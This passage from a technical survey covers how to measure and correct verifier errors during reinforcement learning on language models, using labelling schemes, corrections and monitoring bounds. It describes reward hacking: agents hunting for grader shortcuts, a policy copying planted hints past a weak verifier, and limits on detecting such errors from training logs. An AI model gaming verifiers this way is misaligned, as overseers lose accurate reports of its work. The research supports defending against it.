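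However, an output's rarity on one prompt is weak evidence that it will stay rare across a training set. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's chance of complying at about 5 in a trillion, and a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. A training set with thousands of prompts has many chances to include one that makes a supposedly unreachable output likely enough to occur. Whether attack rates or natural rates better forecast a training run is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

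A failed attack doesn't show that a verifier is reliable. Rajan let an agent work for up to an hour on each of 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where programs grade scientific results, and it got no wrong result accepted. By the rule of three, the same agent with the same budget would succeed on at most about 5% of similar tasks. But when Rajan altered the reference results of 40 tasks in simple ways, such as scaling them or adding noise, five graders accepted clearly wrong results. The agent had finished its attacks on four of those five tasks without getting a wrong result accepted. One grader checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, and gave full marks when the locations it was supposed to check were missing. The agent had been looking for shortcuts, and it is easy to miss a loose tolerance when searching for those.

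Repairing one exploit can leave others open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a single task with several independent exploits, so its method searches again after every repair. Rajan reports that this reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%, which means about one attack in eight still succeeded.

A successful attack is most useful when the auditor then counts how often the same mistake occurs in ordinary outputs. Software can often recognise a known trick, so this may need few new labels. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* found that one of its three judges rewarded empty proofs, so it added a rule that overrides that judge when it scores a proof far above the other two. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 graded attempts (0.7%), and 25 of those came from one of the five models compared, so even an error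 this rare overall could have distorted the comparison.

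## Fourth view, keep measuring on the current policy's outputs

A verifier's error rates depend on the outputs it grades. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong proofs that contain an arithmetic slip and 60% of those that contain a circular argument. If 2% of the policy's wrong proofs are circular, the false-positive rate is about 2%. If training makes half of them circular, the rate rises to about 30%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Proponents of the fourth view conclude that a set of labels gives the verifier's error rates only for the policy that produced the labelled outputs, and that a substantially changed policy needs new labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose false-positive rate was 32% on weaker models' outputs and 83% on stronger models' outputs. A later section covers the separate dispute over how often rates move like this within a training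 run.

### What the training record cannot show

The proof by Moya and colleagues, mentioned at the start, shows that watching the training logs for signs of trouble is not reliable in general, although it would take far less work than labelling. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, and that the monitor's only information about correctness comes from the verdicts. The monitor may have access to everything else, including the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients.

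The proof compares a case where every accepted output is correct with a case where some are wrong. If the runs in both cases start with the same weights and use the same random choices, their first updates are the same. Their weights therefore still match at the second step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. An alarm computed from the record goes off in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

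Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong does not help to find them. The same record is possible whether a given accepted output is correct or wrong, so in at least one of those cases a monitor mislabels it at least half the time. No adjustment computed from the record can guarantee to make wrong accepted outputs rarer without also making correct ones rarer, because swapping the correct and wrong labels could leave the record unchanged. This limit applies to the common practice of penalising a policy for moving far from its starting point.

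These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of correct outputs. Dropping the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct output does not restore the guarantee, because this adds possible sets and removes none. A monitor can still work on a particular task. An engineer who sees a program exit before its tests run, and concludes that it is wrong, is using knowledge of the task that the verdicts do not contain. The engineer may also see in the logs that outputs have become shorter or changed format, which is a good reason to label some of them.

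By itself, a gold label establishes only whether its own output is correct. Conclusions about the unlabelled outputs depend on having drawn the labelled ones at random.

Moya and colleagues also tried using labels to steer training. They trained a small Qwen model to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules, with a deliberately weak verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere, so copying it earned a reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then labelled accepted outputs during training and pushed the policy away from the wrong ones, in a direction chosen to leave the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged. Test outputs were correct 97.2% of the time when they labelled every accepted output,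 and 95.2% of the time when they labelled a random quarter. Labelling a quarter would still take 100,000 labels in a run of a million rollouts with a 40% acceptance rate.

### Correcting a pass rate with old error rates

The acceptance rate is not the share of correct outputs, but someone who knows the verifier's recall and specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) can convert one into the other with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It has the same form as the earlier correction for a labeller's mistakes. If π is the share of correct outputs, then

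π = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J. If developers measure recall and specificity only once, before training, the formula can give wrong results at later checkpoints. In the table, the verifier's recall stays at 95%, but its false-positive rate rises from 2% to 30% as the policy learns to write wrong outputs that pass.

| | Before training | Later, computed with the old rates | Later, in fact |
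|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 48.5% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% (assumed) | 30% |
| Share of outputs correct | 50% | 63.7% | 48% |
| Precision | 97.9% | 98.8% | 74.5% |

With the old rates, the policy appears to have improved by almost 14 points, but it has actually become slightly worse. The verifier's precision also appears to have risen, even though a quarter of the rewards now go to wrong outputs.

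A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of labels, but it does not show whether the verifier's recall and specificity have changed since they were measured. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval that includes the uncertainty in both measured rates. If the developers had measured them on 300 correct and 300 incorrect outputs, the interval around 63.7% would be about 1.8 points either way, even if the rates no longer applied.

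Lee and colleagues state that old rates carry over only if the chance of each verdict, given whether the output is correct, is the same in the old and new outputs. The share of correct outputs may change freely. This makes recall and specificity better candidates for reuse than precision, which changes whenever the policy improves. In their simulation, the labelled set contained between 25% and 75% correct outputs, while the new set always contained 50%. Only the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased, while methods that reused precision or the judge's average error were biased. But the simulated judge's errors depended only on correctness, so its recall and specificity could not drift.

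When the condition fails, the size of the resulting error has an exact formula, derived by Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*:

error in π = (π × change in recall + (1 − π) × change in false-positive rate) / old J.

In the example, this is (0.52 × 0.28)/0.93, or 15.7 points, the gap between 48% and 63.7%. A fall in recall can offset a rise in the false-positive rate, so a corrected figure can be right at one checkpoint even though both rates have changed.

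### Sharing one calibration across models

The same problem arises when evaluators use a judge to score several models. They often label one model's outputs, measure the judge's error rates on them, and use those rates to correct every model's score. Two checkpoints of a training run differ in the same way as two models, though usually by less.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can make a wrong comparison worse. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, separated right from wrong answers fairly well for Qwen (J = 0.38) but hardly at all for Gemma (J = 0.09). The judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, and correcting both models with shared error rates widened the gap to 33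 points (95% interval 19 to 49). A second judge produced the same reversal.

The failure is large because dividing by J multiplies any mismatch between the old rates and the true ones by 1/J. Measuring rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, with labels on each model's own answers, got the sign of the gap right but overestimated its size at 14.9 points.

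Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J with an interval, before sharing a calibration. But a small difference is not enough to justify sharing. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. A developer choosing between two late checkpoints is usually comparing models as close as these.

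A judge's error rates can vary with the length of the attempt. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges grading agents that complete tasks on the web. Recall was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of attempts and 18% to 48% on the longest. The analysis does not show that length itself caused the drop, but a verifier's recall could fall in the same way if a policy's outputs grow during training. Ameur and colleagues also simulated four agents whose attempts differed in features that affect a judge's error rates. Even with perfectly measured average error rates, applying the same correction to all four agents gave estimates that were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. Labelling a random sample of each agent's own attempts kept the bias below 0.3 points.

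### Reweighting old labels

Old labels could in principle still be used if each counted according to how likely the new policy is to write that output. The weight is the probability ratio

w = (probability of the output under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy).

Importance sampling can estimate the verifier's recall and precision on the new policy's outputs from stored outputs that are already labeled. Each stored output gets a weight w, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so an output that has become twice as likely counts double. Let A be 1 if the verifier accepts the output and C be 1 if the output is correct, with both 0 otherwise. Then Σ wAC / Σ wC estimates the new recall, and Σ wAC / Σ wA estimates the new precision. This requires no new labels, because the weights depend only on probabilities that can be computed from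 the two policies.

A language model's probability for an output is a product over its tokens, so w is a product of hundreds or thousands of ratios. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that each ratio typically differs from 1 by about 5%. A few outputs then get very large weights and the rest get weights near zero. If each output has T tokens, 600 reweighted labels carry about as much information as 600 × exp(−0.0025 × T) fresh ones.

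| Tokens in each output | Fresh labels that 600 old ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 100 | 467 |
| 1,000 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 4 |
| 4,000 | less than 1 |

Real token ratios are not independent, and their spread depends on how far the policy has moved, so the exact figures will differ. But when the chain of reasoning is long, the method can become useless after modest training.

Reweighting can also fail on short outputs, because the old labels may not include a trick that the policy now uses often. If one output in 100,000 used the trick before training and one in ten uses it now, 600 old labels almost certainly include no example of it. Reweighting can't make up for the missing examples, and the reweighted estimate won't show that they are missing.

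Grouping outputs by a few features, such as length, and reweighting the groups avoids the product of token ratios. This works only if the verifier's errors depend on nothing else that changes, and every group needs labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups defined by length, type of task and amount of tool use, and treated a group as usable if it had at least five correct and five incorrect labelled attempts. With 600 labels, the usable groups covered only 21% of a new agent's attempts. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, but the typical error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's attempts gave a typical error of about 2 points. The paper doesn't state how many attempts that 12% was, so we can't tell which method needs fewer labels.

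Where no usable labels exist, reporting a range is safer than extrapolating. In one example, the covered groups made up 80% of attempts, and their successes equaled 44.5% of all attempts. The other 20% could have been all failures or all successes, so the overall success rate had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%, and it was actually 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short attempts to all attempts gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

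### A monitoring scheme

The alternative is to collect fresh labels at intervals during the run. A workable scheme combines the methods of the first view:

1. At each checkpoint, generate outputs on a random sample of the training prompts, with the same sampling settings as in training, and record the acceptance rate.
2. Draw one random sample from the accepted outputs and another from the rejected ones, with at most one output per prompt in each. Store each output's probability of selection.
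3. Have labellers judge the outputs without seeing the verdicts. Mix in some outputs of known status, because otherwise a change in the labellers could look like a change in the verifier.
4. Compute precision, recall and the false-positive rate with the two-stratum formulas.
5. Compare the results with an alarm level chosen before the run.
6. If the alarm goes off, pause training, label more outputs of the type that failed, repair the verifier, and resume from a checkpoint that predates the problem.

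The alarm level has to allow for chance. Suppose 1% of accepted outputs are wrong at the start, which the developers consider tolerable, and they label 200 accepted outputs at each of 20 checkpoints. If the error rate stays at 1%, they will find an average of two errors per checkpoint. An alarm set at six or more errors would then go off falsely at only 1.6% of checkpoints, but in 28% of runs. An alarm set at eight or more would go off falsely in 2% of runs. It would have a 79% chance of catching a rise to 5% at any one checkpoint. For a rise to 3%, the chance would be only 25%, or 77% within five checkpoints if the rate stayed there. Developers who need to catch small rises quickly therefore need larger samples.

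Some developers may want to check the policy's accuracy directly, with a second judging model grading many outputs and people labelling a few. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, provide a pass-or-fail test for this. Suppose the developers want to show that fewer than 25% of outputs are wrong, and the judge, on 100 labelled outputs of which 25 were wrong, flagged 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. If exactly 25% of all outputs were wrong, the judge would flag 30%. The test lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty:

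threshold = F − 1.645 × √(F(1 − F)/N + α² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/n₀).

Here F is the expected 30%, N is the number of outputs the judge grades, α is the 25% limit, s and f are the judge's two flagging rates, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and correct labelled outputs. With 10,000 judged outputs, the threshold is 25.0%, which a policy can usually meet only if fewer than about 19% of its outputs are wrong. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be 29.2%. So nearly all of the margin comes from having only 100 labels, and judging more outputs would barely help. The labelled outputs must also come from the checkpoint under test, for the reasons above.

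### The price of repeated looks

A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong each time someone computes one, and over a long run these chances add up. With 200 accepted outputs and no errors, the single-look bound on the share that are wrong is 1.5%. To be 95% sure that *all* the bounds from 20 checkpoints hold, the developers can divide the 5% among them and allow each a 0.25% chance of error. The bound at each checkpoint is then

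1 − 0.0025^(1/200) = 3.0%.

Keeping the bound at 1.5% takes 400 clean labels per checkpoint, or 8,000 in all. The bound rises slowly as the number of checkpoints grows, and would be 3.7% for 100 checkpoints with 200 clean labels each. But splitting the allowance requires fixing the number of looks in advance, so it poorly suits developers who want to check the results as each label arrives and stop when they have seen enough.

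### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after each new label, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. Auditors can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose.

One way to build it is to imagine a series of bets. To test whether the share of accepted outputs that are wrong could be as high as p, the auditor starts with a stake of 1. Before each label, the auditor bets half the current stake that the output is correct, at odds that would be fair if the share were exactly p. A correct output multiplies the stake by 1 + p/(2(1 − p)), and a wrong one halves it. If the true share is p or more, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore rule out p as soon as the stake reaches 20. The upper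 bound at any time is the smallest p ruled out so far.

| Accepted outputs labelled | Errors | Bound for one planned look | Bound valid at every look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

Betting the whole stake each time would match the single-look bound until the first error, which would wipe out the stake. Ameur and colleagues instead average many bets of different sizes, and bet in both directions to get both lower and upper limits. In 200 simulated audits of up to 3,000 attempts, they recomputed the intervals after each attempt. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence, though the confidence sequence's final intervals were wider on average.

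The confidence sequence is one part of their protocol, which begins with labels on a random pilot sample, drawn with known probabilities. The pilot shows whether the judge's error rates vary with features of the attempts, and where its verdicts leave most doubt. A second round puts more labels there, but gives every attempt some minimum chance of selection. For each attempt, the estimate then uses

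prediction + (gold label − prediction) / (probability of selection),

where the prediction comes from the judge's verdict and the attempt's features, and the second term applies only to labelled attempts. Labelling mistakes aside, bad predictions make this noisier without biasing it, because the random labels correct them on average. The protocol finishes with a range of possible ranks for each agent instead of a single order.

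Ameur and colleagues limit the guarantee to a frozen agent on independently drawn tasks and explicitly exclude an agent that is being updated. Labels from different checkpoints therefore cannot go into one sequence, because the error rate can change between checkpoints. Each checkpoint needs its own sequence and a share of the 5%. The main advantage is that an auditor can stop labelling a checkpoint early when its results are clear. The evidence for the protocol comes mostly from simulations, with no new tests on live judging models.

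### Measuring inside the training loop

Some training methods estimate the verifier's errors and use the estimates to change the updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives corrections to the reward that depend on the two error rates. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practical version of Cai and colleagues' method estimates the errors during training by sending outputs to a second, "appeal" verifier.

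Rechecking a random tenth of the rejections would give a rough estimate of recall. If a verifier rejects 60,000 outputs and the appeal verifier overturns 300 of the 6,000 it rechecks, about 3,000 of the rejections were wrong. The estimate uses the current policy's outputs and takes no human time, but it depends on the appeal verifier being correct. If both verifiers reject the same unusual but valid answers, the estimate misses those false negatives. Rechecking only rejections also cannot reveal false positives.

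El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measure the error rates once, before training. They set aside 20% of the problems and corrupt half of the correct answers by changing numbers or inserting bugs, which gives equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers without any labelling. During training they replace each reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J.

If the rates are right, the corrected reward equals the true one on average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% with one reward model. The gains were 2.3 to 4.5 points in three other pairings of model and reward model, and at most 1.5 points on programming.

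The estimates were fairly rough even for the starting policy. With 747 answers of each type, El Mansouri and colleagues' theory guarantees J only to within about 0.11, or 18% to 24% of its value for the two mathematics reward models. The incorrect answers were also made by altering correct ones, and a reward model may accept these more or less often than it accepts a policy's own mistakes. They leave updating the rates during training to future work.

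Outdated rates probably do less harm here than in the Rogan-Gladen example. The version of GRPO they mainly use subtracts the group's average reward, so the false-positive rate cancels out and the correction just divides every advantage by J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A wrong J makes the reward too strong or too weak but does not change which outputs it favours. The correction also cannot stop a policy from learning a trick that gets wrong outputs accepted, because right and wrong accepted outputs for the same prompt still get the same reward.

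Audit-First VAPO uses labels to decide which updates to apply at all. A rule looks at each proposed update and applies it, skips it, or asks a second verifier. The developers write down several candidate rules, run them all on a separate set of outputs, and record every decision before looking at the gold labels. An update counts as harmful if it pushes the policy in the wrong direction. For a target such as "at most 8% of applied updates are harmful", a rule passes if

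(share of all updates that are applied and harmful) − 0.08 × (share applied) + margin ≤ 0.

The margin is √(ln(3G/δ)/(2n)) for G rules, n labels and a total error probability of δ. The formula includes the 3 because the method also bounds the share of updates applied and the number of calls to the second verifier. With ten rules, 1,000 labels and δ = 5%, the margin is √(ln 600/2,000), or 5.7 percentage points.

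That margin is very wide for this purpose. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues applied 41% of the updates, and 7.0% of those were harmful. Even if none had been harmful, the first two terms would come to −3.3 points, so no rule with that coverage could pass with 1,000 labels. Passing would take about 2,900. A rule with exactly the reported results would need about 177,000 labels if it were one of ten rules. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin here because it allows for the largest possible variance, while the actual variance is smaller because harmful updates are rare. Bounds that use the observed variance would need far fewer labels.

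The method handles change by starting a new stage whenever the source of rollouts or the verifier changes. Each stage needs fresh labels and gets a share of the 5%. Splitting the 5% equally over 20 stages widens the margin only from 5.7 to 6.9 points, so most of the added expense is the 20 sets of labels. If no rule passes, training applies no updates until one does. But in a normal run every update changes the policy a little, so developers have to decide how much change to allow within a stage.

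*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) makes evidence part of the training problem by assigning a set cost to each episode, each "audit" that reveals a hidden fact during the episode, and each trusted check of the final outcome. Wang proves a limit similar to that of Moya and colleagues. If two possible worlds give the same free signals and audit results but opposite outcomes, a learner that never uses an outcome check can't guarantee a good policy in both.

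Audits can still be much less expensive than outcome checks. When the outcome depended on the combination of four hidden facts, each hinted at by an early cue, learning from outcome checks alone cost 87 times as much as learning from audits of the separate facts. An outcome gives no signal about any single cue and only a weak signal about all four combined, while each audit gives a stronger signal about its own cue. If the same holds for long solutions, labeling individual steps may be a better use of the budget than labeling final results.

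In a test closer to ordinary RLVR, Wang trained a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it could exploit, and the language model's accuracy fell from 82% to 32%. With a trusted check on 5% of responses, accuracy reached 98%, the same as with a check on every response. The reward combined predictions and checks in the same way as the estimate of Ameur and colleagues. Suppose the reward model predicts 1 for a wrong answer that should earn 0. The answer earns 1 if nobody checks it and 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19 if somebody does, which averages to the correct reward of 0. The method therefore needs no estimate of the verifier's error rates and no assumption that they stay fixed, but the rare, large penalties make the updates noisier. At a 5% rate, a run of a million rollouts would need 50,000 trusted checks, which is feasible with a slow test suite but not if each check takes an engineer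 an afternoon.

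## Whether to spend labels on wrong acceptances or wrong rejections

Labels on accepted outputs mostly measure the false-positive rate, and labels on rejected outputs mostly measure recall. An auditor with a fixed number of labels must therefore decide which error matters more for training. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to put precision first, and Rad and colleagues for the advice to maximise J, which weights recall and the false-positive rate equally.

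The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Rad and colleagues also warn that false positives are "especially dangerous", and Plesner and colleagues withdrew their advice in a revised version of their paper.

### Why random errors scale the learning signal by J

Suppose a share π of the rollouts for a prompt are correct, and the verifier's errors are random, so that each verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. A correct rollout then earns an average reward equal to the recall, r, and an incorrect one earns the false-positive rate, f. The average over the whole group is πr + (1 − π)f. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves

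correct rollout: r − average = (1 − π) × (r − f) = (1 − π)J

incorrect rollout: f − average = −π × (r − f) = −πJ.

With a perfect verifier, the two results would be 1 − π and −π, so random errors multiply both by J. If J is above zero, correct rollouts still become more likely, though more slowly. If J is zero, the updates average to zero. If J is negative, training makes wrong outputs more likely.

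Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for the share of wrong outputs, w, over the course of training:

rate of change of w = −η × J/√(q(1 − q)) × w²(1 − w)².

Here η is the learning rate and q is the acceptance rate. The square root is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. For any J above zero, w eventually falls to zero, so in this model errors slow learning but do not change its final result. At a J of 0.5, Rad and colleagues expect training to need roughly twice as many steps. If training also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, the policy instead settles at an accuracy that depends on J, and more steps do not raise it.

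### Rad and colleagues' test at equal J

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They ran the real tests, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
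|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the order of J and collapse when J is just below zero. The two rows where J is 0.3 are the most useful for an auditor. The verifier that made only false negatives trained a better policy than the one that made only false positives, by 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems.

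Rad and colleagues link this gap to their results for late training, but those results instead favour the verifier with false positives. In their equation, the share of wrong outputs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² (where t is time) if the verifier makes no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if it makes some.

The standard deviation in the same equation is a better explanation. The next table gives the average advantage of correct outputs minus that of incorrect outputs, J/√(q(1 − q)), for the two verifiers with J = 0.3.

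| Share of outputs correct | Perfect verifier | 70% false negatives | 70% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 2.99 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 87.2% | 2.99 | 0.68 | 1.56 |

When the policy is usually wrong, the verifier with false negatives accepts very little, so its rewards vary little and GRPO magnifies each one. At the accuracy where the experiment started, its signal is 2.3 times as strong as that of the verifier with false positives, assuming very large groups. With eight rollouts per group, the ratio falls to about 1.25, because 73% of groups would contain no accepted rollout and produce no update. Once the policy is usually right, the verifier with false positives gives the stronger signal. So even when errors are purely random, which type does more harm depends on how difficult the prompts are, and Rad and colleagues tested only a policy that fails most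 of the time.

A smaller experiment suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks when the rewards were clean. The average fell to 47.8% with 10% false negatives and to 46.8% with 10% false positives. J is 0.9 in both cases, and the equation predicts almost no difference between them for a policy that is right about half the time. However, each figure averages only three runs, and the errors were again random flips.

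### The case for precision, and its withdrawal

Plesner and colleagues based their advice on training runs with two judging models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. A judge read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test, rather than running the tests. The researchers ran the tests to score the policy on 90 other problems.

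The policy's average score was 0.487 at the start. Its best score was 0.900 when it trained on the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges had high recall, but the smaller one was less precise. It gave much higher rewards during training than the larger judge did, even though the policy trained with it was worse.

The first version of the paper concluded that developers should raise precision "even at the cost of decreasing the recall". It argued that a false positive trains the policy to repeat a bad solution, while a false negative makes it try another approach, which does little harm if a problem has many correct solutions.

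The revised version no longer draws this conclusion. Each judge graded a different policy and had only one run, and the judges differed in more than their precision.

Plesner and colleagues also ran a grid of 25 injected error rates, but its design could not show whether wrong acceptances or wrong rejections are worse. For each group of rollouts, one random draw decided whether to turn every passed test into a fail, and another decided whether to turn every failed test into a pass. If only one change happened, all rollouts got the same reward and the group provided no learning signal. If both happened, the rewards were reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the chances of these outcomes unchanged. Runs with swapped rates still differed by up to 2.6 points, so a gap of that size between single runs can be noise.

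### Where J falls short

Other results from Plesner and colleagues are evidence against relying on J alone. With 10% of test results flipped in both directions, J is 0.8 however the flips are arranged. The best score averaged 0.891 when the flips affected whole groups of rollouts, 0.864 when they affected single rollouts and 0.854 when they affected single tests. The last two figures come from two runs each.

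Gupta and Joshi's survey contains larger exceptions. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4. By contrast, one Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, for which J is zero, and 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers still dispute why random rewards helped. The model may have seen the benchmark before, and other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards.

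Precision has a similar weakness as a target, because a verifier with low precision can still give a useful reward. J is positive exactly when precision exceeds π, the share of all outputs that are correct. If a policy is right 10% of the time, a verifier with 30% precision therefore still moves it in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with 25% to 39% precision. Using its verdicts as weights in a vote improved training for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them as a strict filter did harm.

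### TinyV and the cost of wrong rejections

*TinyV* makes the strongest case for labelling rejections. It used a 7-billion-parameter model to write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then reviewed every one of these rejections, and an answer counted as correct only if both models accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejections (38.5%) were wrong. The most common causes were ordinary words in an answer, formatting and notation.

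The researchers checked 200 of these 87,000 by hand and found one mistake, which is good evidence that the answers they counted were correct. The check does not show how many correct answers the two models missed, so the true share may be higher.

Wrong rejections do the most damage on hard prompts. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 57% chance of containing a correct one. If the verifier's recall is 60%, the chance that it accepts at least one correct rollout falls to 39%, and the policy learns nothing from a group with no acceptances. Early in *TinyV*'s training runs, the share of prompts with no correct rollout was 50% according to the checker and 35% according to the reviewing models.

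To repair the errors, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to give rejected answers a second look. This added 6% to the training time.

| Policy and benchmark | Rule-based checker | With second look |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four benchmarks | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard-to-check answers only | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of four benchmarks | 57.2% | 60.0% |
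| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard-to-check answers only | 62.7% | 69.1% |

Much of the average gain comes from the benchmark of hard-to-check answers, which the researchers assembled themselves. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. The training problems were also ones on which the checker had wrongly rejected answers, so training on an ordinary set would probably help less. However, the old checker scored those three benchmarks and may have rejected some of the improved policies' correct answers, which would make the measured gains there too low.

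Rechecking rejected answers with a second model can only add acceptances, so it raises recall but may also raise the false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi point out that the paper does not report the second model's false-positive rate. Anyone who uses this method should therefore label a sample of the answers the second model accepts.

### Splitting 600 labels for a checker and a judge

The sign of J is the first thing to establish, and it takes few labels. In the notation of the two-stratum estimator, with acceptance rate a, precision P and a share m of rejected outputs correct,

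J = a(1 − a)(P − m) / (π(1 − π)).

J is positive whenever accepted outputs are correct more often than rejected ones. If 71% of accepted outputs and 20% of rejected outputs are correct, 30 labels from each group will nearly always show the difference, but labels on accepted outputs alone cannot show it.

After that, the type of verifier is a reasonable guide to which kind of error is more common. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 99% in mathematics. The checkers' average recall is 86% to 93% in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Judging models tend instead to err by accepting wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public programming tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong outputs, while a language model checking olympiad answers caught only 9% to 13%. The language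 model's J therefore cannot exceed 0.13, even if it accepts every correct answer.

Gupta and Joshi compare a rule-based checker and a judge on one set of mathematics problems. The checker has a false-negative rate of 10.4% and a false-positive rate of 0%, while the judge has a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. Suppose half of the policy's outputs are correct and the auditor has 600 labels for each verifier.

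| Labels on accepted / rejected outputs | Checker: errors found | Checker: standard error of recall | Judge: errors found | Judge: standard error of false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 / 450 | 42 | 1.4 points | 131 | 2.9 points |
| 300 / 300 | 28 | 1.7 | 145 | 2.1 |
| 400 / 200 | 19 | 2.0 | 154 | 1.9 |

The first split suits the checker because it finds the most errors, and 150 acceptances with no errors still put an upper bound of about 1.8% on the false-positive rate. An auditor who needs a tighter bound has to use more of the labels on acceptances. The last split suits the judge if false positives are the main worry, and it measures recall about equally well, with a standard error of 2.0 points. An auditor who cares only about J should label the judge's outputs almost evenly, with 319 acceptances and 281 rejections.

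These splits hold only while the policy is right about half the time. If the policy were right 90% of the time, the same judge would wrongly reject 14.6% of all outputs and wrongly accept 3.4%. Most of its errors would be wrong rejections, even though its false-positive rate is twice its false-negative rate. Wrong rejections begin to outnumber wrong acceptances when about two-thirds of outputs are correct.

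The type of verifier can also be a misleading guide to which error is more common. Tests usually err by accepting wrong outputs, but most of the model-written tests meant to block Rajan's exploits rejected the reference fix. It is safer to label about 50 accepted and 50 rejected outputs before deciding how to use the remaining labels.

### An experiment that could settle it

Both comparisons at equal J used random flips, but real errors are rarely random. Xin notes that the main theories of noisy rewards, including that of Rad and colleagues, treat errors as independent of one another. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) illustrates how much the kind of error can matter. In short runs on school mathematics, a reward with 10% random flips kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a correct reward, while one that checked only the answer's format kept 30% and 16%. Egashira and colleagues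 found that a low initial error rate offers little protection if the policy can learn to trigger the error.

Studies of natural verifier errors have so far examined wrong acceptances or wrong rejections, but not both. Zhang trained on programming tests that accept some wrong programs and puts their J well above zero. *TinyV* studied natural wrong rejections. Neither compared the two kinds of error at the same J.

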